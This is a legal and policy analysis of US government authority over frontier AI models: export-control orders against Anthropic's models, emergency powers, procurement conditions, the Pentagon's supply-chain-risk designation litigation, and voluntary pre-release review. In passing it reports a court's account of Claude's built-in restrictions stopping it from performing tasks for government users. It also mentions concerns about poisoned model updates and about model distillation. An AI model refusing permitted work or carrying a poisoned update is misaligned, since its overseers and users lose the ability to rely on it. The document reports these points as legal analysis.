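The EAR define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that this could cover some of a model's outputs, such as instructions for building controlled hacking tools. This theory avoids any argument over whether the user received something, because the user plainly receives the answer.

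The letter instead imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help someone develop. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with hacking, so Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. That would bring the factual dispute about the Amazon technique into court. An order limited to specified outputs would be easier to defend, though harder to enforce.

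The order restricted remote access, which is where Commerce's case is weakest. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that the mere possibility of access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. People who use Fable 5 send questions to a server and get answers back without seeing the weights, the design or the code. BIS also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on those opinions ever since, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

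Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but less so for an organised campaign of millions of queries, which BIS could target without banning every foreign user.

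The essay also says that Anthropic might invoke the exemption for published software. Anthropic never gave the software to anyone, so that argument looks weak unless Commerce insists that using the model amounts to receiving it. In that case, Anthropic had already released it to anyone in the world who opened an account, which looks much more like publication.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. A bill that has passed one chamber is only modest evidence of what the 2018 Congress meant by ECRA. BIS's opinions are better evidence, especially because judges no longer have to defer to an agency that changes its reading.

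### The lawsuit and the hearing

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Legion asked the court to set aside the order, arguing that it exceeded both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Anthropic did not join the case.

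ECRA makes such cases difficult by exempting Commerce's export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual right to have a court review whether an agency acted reasonably. A challenger must generally show that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion's argument about the meaning of "export" is that kind of claim, but a complaint that Commerce misjudged the danger would probably fail.

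Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer is that Commerce expressly kept the right to impose the order again.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order. He said that "is-informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. This may be true of letters under § 744.22, but the lack of review could leave the order's other basis, section 4817, open to challenge. That section directs Commerce to control technologies that an interagency process has identified, so a challenger could ask when that process identified Fable 5 and Mythos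 5. Kessler also said that the risk assessment had come from elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary review process. President Trump set up that process in June under Executive Order 14409. The power can therefore influence developers even if a court would eventually reject it, because few companies will risk criminal penalties to challenge it.

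The June order was fast and forceful but poorly aimed as oversight. It legally restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving all its American users, including any criminals among them. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A developer that wanted to avoid a similar order would not know what standard to meet.

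### Remote access to chips

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export controls in a more conventional way. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, deals with Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but rent time on them in other countries. The rule restricts access to chips, not to models.

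A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries, wherever they are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips, whether in one building or across linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use.

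The rule rests on a more cautious legal theory than the June order. BIS ties the control to a physical chip that is already subject to the EAR and treats a later change in the chip's use as a new transfer that needs its own licence, so it does not have to claim that renting computing power is itself an export. The rule also applies to a whole class of companies, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster nonetheless describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements as contestable.

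The rule can slow the training of large models by Chinese companies, but it does not limit what an American developer trains in the United States or releases to the public.

### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA may suit remote access better than the EAR do, because it covers transactions, not only exports. After declaring an emergency, the President can "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury Department has already used the Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. A President could also require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Bullock and colleagues describe this option as a partial licensing regime.

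IEEPA requires that the emergency come wholly or substantially from outside the United States and that each transaction have a foreign element. An American company that trains a model at home and offers it only to Americans would therefore fall outside the Act. The government could argue that weights posted on the internet inevitably reach foreigners, but it would then face IEEPA's exemption for "information" and "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the flow of ideas across borders. Nobody knows whether weights qualify. Legion argues that Fable 5 and its outputs do, and a model's written answers seem more likely to qualify than the model itself.

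The government's most developed plan for using IEEPA on AI was a rule proposed in January 2024 under Executive Order 14110. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of malicious cyber activity. The proposal relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. It was much less controversial than the reporting rule under the Defense Production Act, probably because it so clearly concerned foreign customers. The order's revocation withdrew the instruction to require the AI reports but left IEEPA unchanged.

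A ban on selling model access to a hostile country, or a licence requirement for such sales, would be fairly secure under IEEPA. The Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), but it accepted that the President can prohibit transactions, and the Act expressly mentions licences. Both measures are therefore much closer to the Act's accepted uses than the tariffs were. A levy on those sales would probably fail for the same reason that the tariffs did.

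The ruling is less helpful to a President who wants to control AI inside the United States. The government might argue that it can require a licence to release a model to Americans because foreigners would also use it. A court could answer, as the majority did about tariffs, that a broad word in an emergency statute does not grant a different kind of power.

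## Federal contracts, consumer protection and voluntary model review

The federal government can set terms for the AI models it buys without any foreign connection, even for a model that an American company trains in the United States and sells only to Americans. The effect of those terms depends on how much the company wants the government's business.

### Safety conditions in federal contracts

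The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, or Procurement Act, lets the President "prescribe policies and directives" for federal purchasing. Its purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for procurement. Courts generally uphold a President's contract conditions if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to that purpose. Bullock and colleagues describe the test as lenient and think an order putting safety conditions into all AI-related contracts would probably pass it.

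The government would write such a condition into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Parts of it require agencies to include a standard clause in every contract of a certain type. For example, contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners require suppliers to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI clause could require contractors to follow specified practices when training frontier models, and to hold back any sufficiently advanced model until government or outside experts have reviewed it. It could also require them to report each purchase or sale of advanced chips. The clause would cover all of a company's frontier models, including those it never sells to the government, so for contractors it would work much like a licensing requirement.

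That breadth would also make it vulnerable in court. A rule that agencies may buy only tested AI has an obvious link to economical purchasing, because unreliable software wastes money. The link is much weaker for a rule about which other models the supplier may release to the public. Appeals courts also disagree about whether the major questions doctrine limits this power.

Conditions are harder to attach to grants than to contracts. The Constitution gives Congress the power over spending, so Bullock and colleagues expect most new grant conditions to need legislation. But agencies have considerable discretion in running grant programmes. Under Executive Order 14110, the White House published a framework in April 2024 for screening the customers of DNA synthesis companies, and recipients of federal research funding had to follow it.

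A developer can avoid all these safety conditions by declining federal money. As a partial fix, LawAI proposes a clause barring federal contractors from doing business with companies that ignore the conditions. A developer that gave up its own federal contracts would then lose contractors as customers too. Bullock and colleagues call the clause novel and aggressive but think it would probably hold up in court.

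### The supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried something similar, but as a punishment. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth said on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

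Hegseth relied on two statutes that both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology for federal agencies |
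| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

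In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so the government instead cited the risk of a poisoned update. Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but it came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against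 Anthropic for its public criticism.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On the First Amendment, he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

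The difference in wording partly explains why the two courts split. Section 4713 covers "any person", so it is easier to apply to a friendly American company than a statute about adversaries. The majority also read "manipulate" neutrally, as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association. CCIA objects that this turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk just by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Her reading fits the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" better. The wording does not explain the disagreement over the First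 Amendment, where the courts drew opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the section 4713 exclusion stands, even though Lin has struck down the other designation.

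The California case also bears on LawAI's partial fix. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that the Justice Department described a much narrower designation in court, which would let defence contractors keep using Claude for their other work. LawAI's clause would rest on the Procurement Act, so the concession does not rule it out. But the government would still have to explain how a contractor's unrelated business with a developer affects the cost or efficiency of federal purchasing. LawAI therefore seems slightly overconfident that the clause would survive.

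If it did survive, it would be powerful. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Lin cited unrebutted evidence from Anthropic that reinstating all the government's measures would cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", with heavy losses among defence contractors and related customers. A developer might give up the contract much more easily than those customers.

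Neither ruling stops the government from choosing its suppliers. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to pick another AI vendor, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his own authority. A future administration could therefore refuse to buy from developers with poor safety practices and, on the D.C. Circuit's reading, might also be able to exclude them formally. As with the Defense Production Act, though, a President can also use this power against a developer's safety restrictions, which is how the government has used it so far.

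### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that have no federal contracts. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat releasing a model without proper safety measures as unfair, much as it has treated poor data security. Most of its data security cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits, and several required the company to delete models built from illegally collected data. The FTC can also use section 6(b) to demand confidential information for industry studies without alleging wrongdoing, which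 could help the government track who is training frontier models. These powers are poorly suited to national-security risks. The FTC has little experience with threats such as weapons development, and the victims of an attack may never have used the product. It would also have to develop safety standards one case at a time. LawAI saw little sign in 2024 that the FTC wanted broader responsibility for AI safety.

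### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The Trump administration's main programme for examining frontier models is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order invokes the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" but names no statute that would let an agency inspect or block a model.

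It gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
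- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The Commerce Department's standards institute has only a consulting role, although it already had agreements to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

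The 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners rather than to the public, so the government could see the model well before most customers do. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

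Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the model-review section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also does not specify what happens if a developer declines to take part or a model does badly in testing. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the lack of provisions on non-participation leaves agencies room to create incentives for taking part.

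The review leaves large gaps in oversight even if everyone cooperates. It measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The paper also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a target.

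### The limits on GPT-5.6

The government began influencing releases before the framework was due. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". It had also told the government which partners were included. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress quotes all three statements.

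The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October. That day, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the final version matches the order.

### The charge of licensing without a statute

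Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article on de facto licensing, thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, largely agrees. These groups often disagree about regulation, so the charge is harder to dismiss as partisan.

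All of them object that developers don't know what standard they have to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that the administration knows what would make it comfortable with a broad release. Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI, but he thinks the present system is worse than formal licensing. A licensing agency created by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow companies to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back. The order would not help a developer in that position, because it creates no right enforceable in court.

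Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or delaying one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the President's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He also acknowledges that another administration might have acted the same way against Anthropic's Mythos model.

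The administration describes the programme as voluntary cooperation. In the order, Trump wrote that his administration refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and would work with industry to secure government and private systems. The Congressional Research Service also describes the order as part of a federal approach that relies mainly on voluntary testing. On this account, the restriction on Anthropic was a separate measure under export-control law.

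The administration's description matches the text of the order, which did not require OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The critics describe more accurately how the programme worked in June, because a developer deciding whether to refuse a request had just seen the government shut off a competitor's models. Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony also linked export controls to the review, which makes it difficult to treat the two programmes as separate.

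The term "licensing" still overstates what the government has shown it can do. A licensing agency can legally forbid a release. The June export order had a foreign basis that would not support a ban on serving Americans, and OpenAI's limited launch depended on the company's consent. That consent also makes the arrangement hard to contest, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court.

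### What pending bills would add

Conner wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose each use, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. Current law gives the President no such power over domestic releases. Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in 2026, as early attempts to address some of these issues. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

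Other bills would make testing mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require developers of certain models to evaluate them before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets out security testing and transparency rules for frontier models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI wants the government to set binding standards, penalise developers that break them and follow a defined procedure before it pauses or restricts a model. It also wants independent checks on developers. The government would carry out these checks at first and could later hand them to private firms it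 had approved.

Anthropic has circulated its own confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give the government a domestic power it now lacks and developers a hearing that Anthropic did not get in June. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require private evaluators to have a licence, whereas ARI would have the government approve them.
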